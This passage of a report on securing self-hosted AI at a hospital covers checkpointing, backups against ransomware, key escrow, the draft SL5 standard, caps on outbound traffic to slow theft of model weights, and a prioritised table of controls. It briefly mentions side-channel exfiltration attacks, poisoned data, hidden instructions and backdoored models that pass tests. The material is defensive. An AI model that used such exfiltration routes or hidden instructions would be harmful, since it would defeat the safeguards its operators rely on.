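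share of time lost = w/T + T/(2M)

If the two terms are multiplied together, *T* cancels out. Two numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are equal, so the best interval is the one where w/T = T/(2M), which gives:

T = √(2 × w × M)

If writing a checkpoint takes five minutes and failures come every 3.1 hours (186 minutes), as Meta's did, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 5 × 186), or about 43 minutes. The run still loses 23 percent of its time, half to writing checkpoints and half to repeating lost work. Meta reported that it trained effectively more than 90 percent of the time. By the same formula, each save can't have held up training for more than about a minute. Many systems now keep this pause short by copying the data to ordinary memory first and writing it to disk while training continues.

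John Young of IBM published the formula in 1974. It assumes that failures occur at random and that saving takes little time compared with the time between failures. Restart time doesn't change the best interval because it is the same however often the software saves.

For the hospital's fine-tuning, with a one-minute save and a failure every four months, the formula gives an interval of about ten hours between saves. Power cuts and software crashes are more frequent than GPU failures, so an hourly save is sensible and takes under 2 percent of the time. Each checkpoint contains the fine-tuned weights, so someone has to delete the old ones or protect them as carefully as the final version.

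### Ransomware and copies that nobody can reach

Ransomware attackers usually look for a victim's backups too. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94 percent of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to damage their backups, and more than half of those attempts succeeded. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists ransomware among the common attacks on data centres and cites a 2024 attack on Bender, a German company that supplies them with power equipment.

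In May 2021 criminals encrypted most of the computers of Ireland's public health service. They had gained access eight weeks earlier, when an employee opened an infected file. Within a week they handed over the decryption key without payment, but the service took until September to decrypt all its servers. A review by the accounting firm PwC found that the service had only occasionally copied its backups to offline tape, so without the key it would probably have lost data permanently.

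An air gap makes the usual version of this crime harder, because the criminals can't steer the attack from outside. A worm that arrives on a drive can still encrypt files without instructions, and so can an angry administrator. The hospital's backups therefore need their own protection:

- At least one copy should be on media that nobody can change from the network, such as an ejected tape or a write-once disc.
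- The backup machine should log in to the AI servers and fetch the data. If the servers can write to the backups, whoever controls the servers can erase them.
- The hospital should keep several older generations. After an intrusion like the Irish one, the newest eight weeks of copies could contain the attackers' software.
- The two administrators shouldn't both be able to delete every copy.

A backup can't be relied on until someone has restored data from it. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database by mistake, and the company found that none of its five backup and replication methods was working properly. It lost about six hours of data, and would have lost more if someone had not happened to make a copy by hand.

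The hospital can test its own copies once a year by giving a blank machine, the contents of the safe and the written instructions to someone who didn't write the instructions. The test ends when the restored system answers the weekly questions and finds the same passages in the records as before. Small differences in wording are normal on a different GPU. The hospital's real recovery time is the length of the test plus the wait for new servers, even if the plan gives a different figure.

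### Keys and the price of an extra copy

Destroying the encryption key is a good way to wipe an old disk, but a fire that burns the only copy of the key also makes the data unrecoverable. If the key is stored in a security chip on the server's board, a disk that survives the fire may be useless without that board. A hospital that relies on a passphrase known only to two administrators loses it if both leave or are killed in the fire.

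Key escrow means leaving a copy of the key with someone trustworthy. That person then becomes a target, so organizations usually split the key among several people, none of whom can use their share alone. For example, to let any two of three people recover a secret number *s*, someone picks a random number *a* and gives them the values s + a, s + 2a and s + 3a. Doubling the first value and subtracting the second gives *s*. One value alone reveals nothing useful, because some choice of *a* would fit any secret. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one value reveals nothing at all about the secret. The hospital could give one share to its medical director and one to its solicitor, and keep the third in a bank's safe.

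The same trade-off applies to the data. RAND advised AI developers to gather the copies of their weights onto a small number of closely guarded machines, but protecting against fire requires copies in several places. Suppose each storage site has a 2 percent chance of burning down and a 2 percent chance of theft each year, all independent. Keeping three copies at separate sites instead of one cuts the chance of losing every copy to fire from 2 percent to less than one in 100,000, but raises the chance that a thief gets at least one from 2 percent to nearly 6 percent.

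Encryption breaks the link between the risk of loss and the risk of theft, provided the key is never stored with the copies. The key is tiny, and splitting it into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, makes it both safer and easier to recover. If each share has the same 2 percent risks of loss and theft, the chance of losing two shares is about 0.1 percent, and so is the chance that thieves get two.

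Old backups also keep records that the hospital has since deleted, perhaps because the law or a patient required it. Searching a shelf of tapes for one person's letters is impractical. If each month's backup is encrypted with its own key, the hospital can destroy that key when the retention period ends, which makes the backup unreadable without having to remove the tape.

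## Security designs and standards, and what they ask of an organisation

The hospital now has dozens of sensible precautions to take, from photographing circuit boards to splitting an encryption key three ways, but only two administrators to do the work. Standards help an organisation choose among precautions and put them in order. The strictest published standard for AI is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Meeting it would cost far more than the hospital's servers, but it is still a useful place to start because a smaller site can go through its measures and see what it would give up by leaving each one out.

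### How the SL5 draft works

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their SL5 overlay in March 2026 for AI developers facing RAND's highest class of attacker. The overlay keeps the wording of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and adds stricter values or extra guidance to particular entries. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force wants developers that have prepared these measures to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

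The developer's network has no link to any outside network, though it may join several of the developer's own sites. It contains weight enclaves, smaller networks with the only machines that can read the protected weights. An enclave runs only software that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. Researchers, and AI models that carry out experiments, work in the wider network under looser rules, so most people never use a machine that holds the weights.

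All this equipment stands in rooms built to meet part of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on facilities for their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that also muffles speech. The rooms have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and people enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

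The room also blocks radio waves and filters its power supply to stop anyone following the machines' activity from the mains. The racks in an enclave add another shield, which must weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. A radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so the shield has about the same effect as moving the receiver 100,000 times further away. Guri's RAMBO attack worked at 3 metres, so a receiver 3 metres from a shielded rack would do about as well as one 300 km from an unshielded computer. The comparison is rough at the lowest frequencies, and it assumes that the rack door is shut and every cable filtered. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

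Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter these rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The developer does the vetting itself, using a disclosure form modelled on the US government's, and repeats it every 13 months for people at the highest level. Two people must also approve any sensitive operation on the weights or their keys.

Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row. The second encrypts data that the first has already encrypted, so an attacker who breaks one still sees only ciphertext from the other. The devices come from different companies because two from the same manufacturer might well have the same flaw.

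The requirements for accelerators go beyond what any chip now on sale provides. The chip itself must decide which memory the host can reach, encrypt its links to other chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering, perhaps by erasing its secrets when it detects an intruder. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor's protected mode for some of this, and the TEE.fail researchers broke that mode on current servers. An attacker who controls the host could also combine approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that carries data out. To counter this, researchers in 2024 proposed firmware for Huawei's Ascend chips that accepts operations only in an approved order. Features like these have to be in the design before the chip goes to the factory, so developers need to ask for them years ahead.

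Before accepting a delivery, the developer tests a sample of the accelerators. It checks that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. One chip is enough to reveal a fault that all of them share. Finding a few altered chips is much harder. If a share *p* of the chips has been altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is:

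1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips were altered, the developer would have to test 299 for a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. If an attacker had altered ten chips in a delivery of 100,000, a sample of 299 would include one of them only about 3 percent of the time, and the test would still have to detect the alteration. Sampling is therefore better for checking the manufacturer's claims than for finding targeted tampering. The hospital has only sixteen GPUs, so it can test every one, as long as the test doesn't damage them.

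### What the SL5 draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues name three questions whose answers could change the design:

- Can a private company vet its staff well enough, or does it need the government's help? Companies can't use the sources that a government investigator can, and some US states restrict how closely employers may monitor employees.
- Can anyone reliably detect poisoned data and hidden instructions? The draft holds all outside data in a separate staging area until software has screened it and people have reviewed anything suspicious, but the detection itself is unsolved research.
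- Can two encryption devices protect a long-distance link against a leading state? If they can't, developers would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model at several sites.

According to an appendix, the government inspects and accredits its own ICD 705 rooms, but under the draft a company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies the company's rooms. That person may be under pressure to approve an expensive building that the company wants to open on time.

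Nobody has reported building a site to this draft, so there is no evidence yet of how it performs. Other standards are on the way. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centres, a NIST framework for their security and a RAND standard for SL3. RAND designed SL3 to stop criminal gangs and insiders, who are the hospital's main worries, so the SL3 standard may be the most useful of these for an ordinary organisation.

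### A cap on outbound traffic

Weights are much larger than the text a model produces. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who has beaten every other defence would still need too long to get the weights out. They leave the number to each organisation, and it follows from a division:

cap = size of the model in bits ÷ shortest acceptable time for theft

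To keep a 1 TB model from being copied out within a year, an organisation must hold its total outbound traffic below about 254 kbit/s, which is slower than most home internet connections. This limit is the model's 8 trillion bits divided by the roughly 31.5 million seconds in a year.

That is still plenty for text. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model chooses from up to 262,144 (2^18) tokens, 18 bits are enough to identify each one, so the cap allows about 14,000 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per answer, around 280 people can receive answers at once. Images fit less well, since a single 1 MB image would use the whole allowance for 32 seconds.

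The same cap gives much less protection to anything smaller:

| What leaves at 254 kbit/s | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1 TB | 1 year |
| The same model stored in half as many bits per weight | 500 GB | 6 months |
| The hospital's model | 70 GB | 26 days |
| Small set of fine-tuned additional weights | 200 MB | Under 2 hours |
| Source code and research notes | 100 MB | 53 minutes |
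| One patient record of 3,000 characters | 3 KB | 0.1 seconds |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.001 seconds |

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave. Preventing the hospital's 200 MB of additional weights from leaking out within a year would require a cap of about 51 bits, or fewer than three tokens, per second, which is slower than one doctor reads. A cap cannot protect the patient records, because any useful answer may contain part of one.

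Large models need some margin too. A thief could compress the weights before sending them, as the second row shows. A state operation can last several years, so a developer who wants a model to stay secret for three years should divide the cap by three. The answers also have value, because a rival could train an imitation on them. At 14,000 tokens a second, about 440 billion tokens could leave in a year.

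The cap also has to cover every route by which weights could leave, and IAPS lists management networks and covert channels among these, besides the main network. BitJabber, a laboratory radio attack, reached 300 kbit/s over 3 metres, which is faster than the cap. Without shielded racks, a thief might get the model out sooner by radio than through the approved link. The limit should also be physical, for example a cable interface that can't run any faster, since an administrator could change a software setting.

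### RAND's inference data centre

SL5 is hard to reach partly because the draft has to allow for research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) covers a building used only to run finished models. RAND says organisations could build one now with proven technology, and recommends starting detailed design and prototypes.

RAND combines several defences. Partitioning divides the system into separate realms, so that a break-in at one doesn't open the rest. Data diodes between the realms let data flow in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no signal can travel back, whatever the software does. The sender therefore gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so senders usually add spare data that lets the receiver repair errors.

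In a system of this kind, questions could enter through one diode and answers leave through another. An attacker outside couldn't send commands back through the exit diode, but hidden data could still leave inside the answers unless something else limits or checks the traffic.

The protocols that carry messages between realms are formally verified, which means that engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. The proof does not catch mistakes in the specification itself. When researchers in Australia verified a small operating system kernel called seL4 in 2009, the proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. Nobody could do this for a whole inference server such as vLLM, which is far larger and changes every few weeks. A verified design therefore has to be small and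 stay the same.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the building unsuitable for general use, and recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young (2026) explain how they arrived at similar restrictions in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. These slides, from March, probably describe an earlier stage of the same project, since Comer works at RAND. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, worked out the steps the data centre has to perform and removed every feature it could do without. The resulting service, which they compare to a factory, runs intermittently and tolerates delays, on custom equipment with no networking and very few people on site.

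Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited benefit. This is the most transferable idea in either design for the hospital, because removing a feature requires no spending. If its servers never need to run a researcher's code or let the model write to patient records, the administrators can remove those abilities and no longer have to guard them. The rest of the design suits the hospital poorly, because doctors need answers while the patient is in the room, and software that never changes would leave known flaws open to attack through a crafted image or letter.

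### Controls for the example hospital

Common security standards suit the hospital better than they suit a frontier developer. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank survey, these standards weren't designed for clusters that train large models. Most of the traffic in such a cluster runs between accelerators, where no firewall can inspect it, and a checkpoint saved for recovery is also a portable copy of the model. The hospital's two servers mostly answer questions, so they avoid much of this problem.

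The survey recommends starting from the high-impact baseline of SP 800-53, which has 370 controls and enhancements. If each took two hours a year to maintain and document, the total would be 740 hours a year. The hospital can avoid much of this work because its existing policies already cover matters such as hiring, fire drills and door badges. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) takes the proportionate approach that a small site needs, assigning safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life to reduce its most relevant risks.

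Four other official documents fill in the detail:

- NIST SP 800-161 covers the risks of buying from suppliers.
- NIST SP 800-193 covers firmware. A machine should accept only authentic updates, detect corrupted firmware and restore a good copy. Manufacturers have to build this in, so the hospital can only make it a condition of purchase.
- NIST SP 800-34 covers recovery planning, and begins by ranking services according to the harm an outage would do and setting a recovery time for each. The Daejeon data centre had graded its systems, but its manual set no target times for recovering them.
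- *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in April 2024, covers organisations that run models developed by somebody else. It recommends checking and testing a model before use, isolating its weights, protecting its interface and bringing in outside experts for security tests.

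The codes in this table are entries in SP 800-53, and "joint guidance" means *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The controls are in order of priority:

| | Layer | Control | Official guidance | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data | Encrypt every disk and backup, and check each drive that leaves against a list of serial numbers | SC-28, MP-6 | Yes |
| 2 | Recovery | Keep one offline copy in another building and one in another town, and rebuild from them once a year | SP 800-34; CP-4, CP-9 | Yes |
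| 3 | Staff | Give everyone their own login, keep logs where administrators can't edit them, and require a second person's approval for bulk copying | AC-3(2), AU-9; joint guidance | Yes, with a third person |
| 4 | Transfers | Use one import computer and write-once discs, and disable other USB storage | AC-4, MP-7 | Yes |
| 5 | Network | List every device, put the BMCs on their own network, and test from inside for outside connections | CM-8, SC-7, SC-7(10) | Yes |
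| 6 | Room | Lock it, log and escort visitors, install automatic extinguishing, and keep large batteries elsewhere | PE-3, PE-8, PE-13 | Yes |
| 7 | Inference server | Require a login, run only approved software, and update monthly with a faster route for emergencies | CM-7(5), SI-2; joint guidance | Yes |
| 8 | Model | Check the file's hash, refuse formats that can run code, repeat fixed test questions, and restrict each search to one patient | SI-7; joint guidance | Yes, but a backdoor may pass |
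| 9 | Purchasing | Buy from authorised sellers, with the contract terms below | SP 800-161; SR-5, SR-11 | Yes, against fraud |
| 10 | Firmware | Reinstall signed firmware on arrival, and compare startup measurements on another computer | SP 800-193; SI-7(9) | Mostly |
| 11 | Accelerators | Turn on error correction and confidential computing | SC-49 | Partly, since interposers can defeat the latter |
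| – | Emissions | Shielded room and racks | PE-19(1) | No |
| – | Chips | X-ray inspection and custom-built parts | SR-10, SA-20 | No |
| – | Guarding | Two specially vetted people present day and night | PE-2(3), PS-3 | No |

Disk encryption comes first because it is cheap and protects data when drives are stolen, returned to the supplier after a failure or sold with old servers. Recovery comes second because a fire could end the service for months without any attacker. The next two rows cover trusted people and portable drives, which account for most of the documented breaches of isolated networks. Firmware comes lower because an attacker usually needs access to the management network or the building first, and the measures in rows 5 and 6 make both harder to get. A hospital that has already found that its BMCs can be reached from the wards should fix that before anything else. The Foundation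 for American Innovation also wants operators to treat the management network as their most sensitive one.

The measures in the table vary in time and cost. Automatic extinguishing needs a contractor and perhaps a new room, while disabling USB storage is a software setting. The hospital should start the quick jobs immediately, even those lower in the table, and order the building work at the same time.

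The hospital cannot meet the bottom three rows and should record that it accepts those risks. RAND scores emissions and tamper-resistant hardware as relevant mainly to state attackers, so accepting the risks is reasonable for a regional hospital. A military hospital might decide differently, and could ask its government for a room that already meets ICD 705.

The hospital also doesn't need SL5's paired encryption devices. If it moves one server to another building, a cable will carry patient data across the grounds. The standard encryption built into ordinary network equipment is enough to protect that data, though a locked duct for the cable is a cheap addition.

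### What to put in a purchase contract

SL5 developers must keep an inventory of their suppliers, assess each one continuously, and pass their security requirements down to subcontractors. They should buy from several companies where the market allows it. The hospital can't audit a server maker, and with two servers it gains little by splitting the order. Its strongest moment is before it signs, when a salesperson still wants the order. The contract can settle these points:

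- The seller is authorised by the manufacturer, and every part is new and eligible for support.
- The manufacturer or seller sends the list of serial numbers separately from the shipment, so that someone who swaps a part in transit can't also change the list.
- The hospital keeps failed disks. Many suppliers offer this for an extra fee, and it removes the need to trust them with patient data.
- The supplier provides firmware updates for a stated number of years, in a form that staff can download and carry in, and tells the hospital about serious flaws.
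- The supplier names its subcontractors and doesn't change them without asking. Unregistered subcontractors did the work that caused the Daejeon fire.
- The supplier commits to a delivery time for replacement servers.
- Everything works offline, including licences.

F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks* warns that most AI security tools depend on cloud services to validate licences and update their lists of known attacks. Buyers easily forget this dependence. A disconnected tool gradually stops recognising new threats, and may stop working when it can't renew its licence. F5 sells products for this market, but the hospital can test the claim by running a trial copy of a tool on a disconnected machine with the clock set a year ahead.

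The contract helps most against fraud and neglect. A dishonest supplier can still sign it and break it, so the hospital should reinstall the firmware and check the serial numbers itself.

### The staff a secure room needs

The SL5 rule that two people must be present at all times requires about ten full-time staff, before allowing for overlap between shifts. Two people around the clock make 17,520 hours a year, and someone who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks, after holidays, sickness and training, provides 1,760. If each cost $70,000 a year, ten staff would cost $700,000, which is more than the hospital might pay for both servers. Comer and Young's design avoids much of this cost by having very few people on site. This also reduces the number of potential insider threats, but broken machines take longer to get repaired.

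A hospital can limit the two-person rule to times when the server room is open. If the room is open for four hours a week, two people together spend 416 hours a year there, about a quarter of one full-time job. The second person could be a security guard, who wouldn't understand the commands on the screen but would notice somebody removing a disk.

The other security work takes longer. These hours are guesses for a site of this size, and each organisation should replace them with its own:

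| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Monthly updates, including tests and transfer (24 hours each) | 288 |
| Reading the logs (3 hours a week) | 156 |
| Weekly test questions and file checks | 52 |
| Quarterly checks of firmware and isolation | 64 |
| Annual rebuild from backups | 40 |
| Contracts, training and records | 100 |
| Total | 700 |

That is about 40 percent of one person's time. With the two-person rule for the room, security takes nearly two thirds of a job, not counting time spent helping doctors or repairing faults. Two administrators can manage that, but the work doesn't arrive evenly. If each is away for eight weeks a year and their absences never overlap, the hospital has only one of them for 16 weeks, nearly a third of the year. During those weeks, any rule that requires both to approve something will either stop the work or be ignored. The hospital needs at least one more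 person who can approve changes, such as its information security officer.

### What surveys say about skills, outages and cost

ISC2, a professional body, surveyed nearly 16,000 security workers in 2024. Two thirds said their organisation was short of security staff, and 90 percent reported gaps in their team's skills, most often in AI (34 percent). ISC2 earns money from training and certificates, and its respondents have an interest in reporting a shortage. The survey also doesn't measure whether understaffed teams suffer more breaches. It is still a fair warning to a hospital that must find someone who understands GPU drivers, network security and medical privacy at a public-sector salary.

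The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, surveys operators about outages every year. In its 2023 survey, 55 percent had experienced an outage in the previous three years. Of those who described their latest significant outage, 54 percent said it had cost more than $100,000 and 16 percent more than $1 million. Power problems were the leading cause of serious outages. Uptime has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells services meant to reduce outages. The respondents run professional data centres, so the cost figures don't apply to a hospital's server room, but power is probably a leading cause of serious outages there too. The survey doesn't compare owned servers with the cloud.

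Cost comparisons often come from companies with something to sell. In 2024 the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group published an analysis, commissioned by the server maker Dell, which concluded that running language models on Dell's machines could be up to 75 percent cheaper than in a public cloud. The results of such studies depend on how busy the machines are assumed to be, and a rough calculation for the hospital shows how much.

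Suppose each of the two servers costs $300,000 and lasts four years, so the pair costs $150,000 a year. Electricity at full load, including cooling, would add about $40,000 and half an administrator's time $60,000, for a total of $250,000 a year. Renting sixteen similar GPUs day and night at $3 an hour each would cost $420,000 a year, so owning is cheaper if the hospital would otherwise rent them more than about 60 percent of the time.

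A managed service charges by the token instead. If 1,000 doctors each ask 20 questions a day and each question uses 5,000 tokens, including the extracts from the record, the hospital uses 100 million tokens a day. At $1 per million tokens, that costs $36,500 a year, about a seventh of the cost of owning the servers. The hospital could narrow the gap by buying fewer GPUs, because its model doesn't need sixteen for this load. Prices change quickly, but a site with light use should expect to pay more for the control that comes with owning its hardware.

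### Comparison with a cloud provider

An isolated cloud from a vendor, such as the Google Distributed Cloud that NATO chose, is a middle option between a public cloud and the hospital's own servers, because the vendor usually helps to run it.

| | Own servers | Public cloud | Vendor-run isolated cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read prompts | Own administrators | Provider's staff, unless technical limits hold | Vendor's operators on site, and own administrators |
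| Guards and fire protection | The hospital's own | Professional | Depends on whose building it is in |
| Urgent software fixes | Days to weeks | Often within hours or days | Days to weeks, after the vendor prepares them |
| Spare hardware after a fire | Months, unless bought beforehand | Usually available | Depends on the contract |
| Works without the internet | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost for a small site | High | Low | Probably highest |

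A large provider does several of the jobs on the hospital's list better than the hospital could, and it can move a customer to another machine when one fails. But one mistake by the provider can affect many customers. In 2023 a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including US government departments. The following year, a US government review board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. The attackers could not have reached an air-gapped hospital.

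In the cloud, the hospital would still have to manage its own accounts and data. Confidential computing can reduce how much a customer has to trust the provider's staff, though the interposer attacks showed its limits. Contracts also help, because a provider that handles patient data in the United States takes on legal duties of its own under HIPAA.

Isolated clouds suit governments better than hospitals. According to Shakudo, a company that sells AI software for private systems, US defence work can keep sensitive but unclassified data in an authorised private cloud or on dedicated servers, while Secret data needs a dedicated classified cloud or a fully air-gapped site. Fewer providers are eligible as the classification rises. The vendor of such a service employs cleared staff and tests its own updates, which saves the customer much of the work. But the customer can't inspect most of the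 software and may find it hard to leave the service.

For military or intelligence work, Viggh and Tsagaratos have a good case for isolation, because the attackers are states and the queries themselves are secret. For the hospital the choice is less clear. If its regulator accepts a cloud contract and its use is light, a managed service is cheaper and probably safer than servers that nobody has time to patch. Its own servers make more sense if the law forbids sending the data to a cloud provider, if doctors must have the system when the internet is down, or if the hospital already has staff for other sensitive machines. The administrators can test whether it has enough staff by asking who would carry in an urgent fix while one of them is on holiday and the other is ill.
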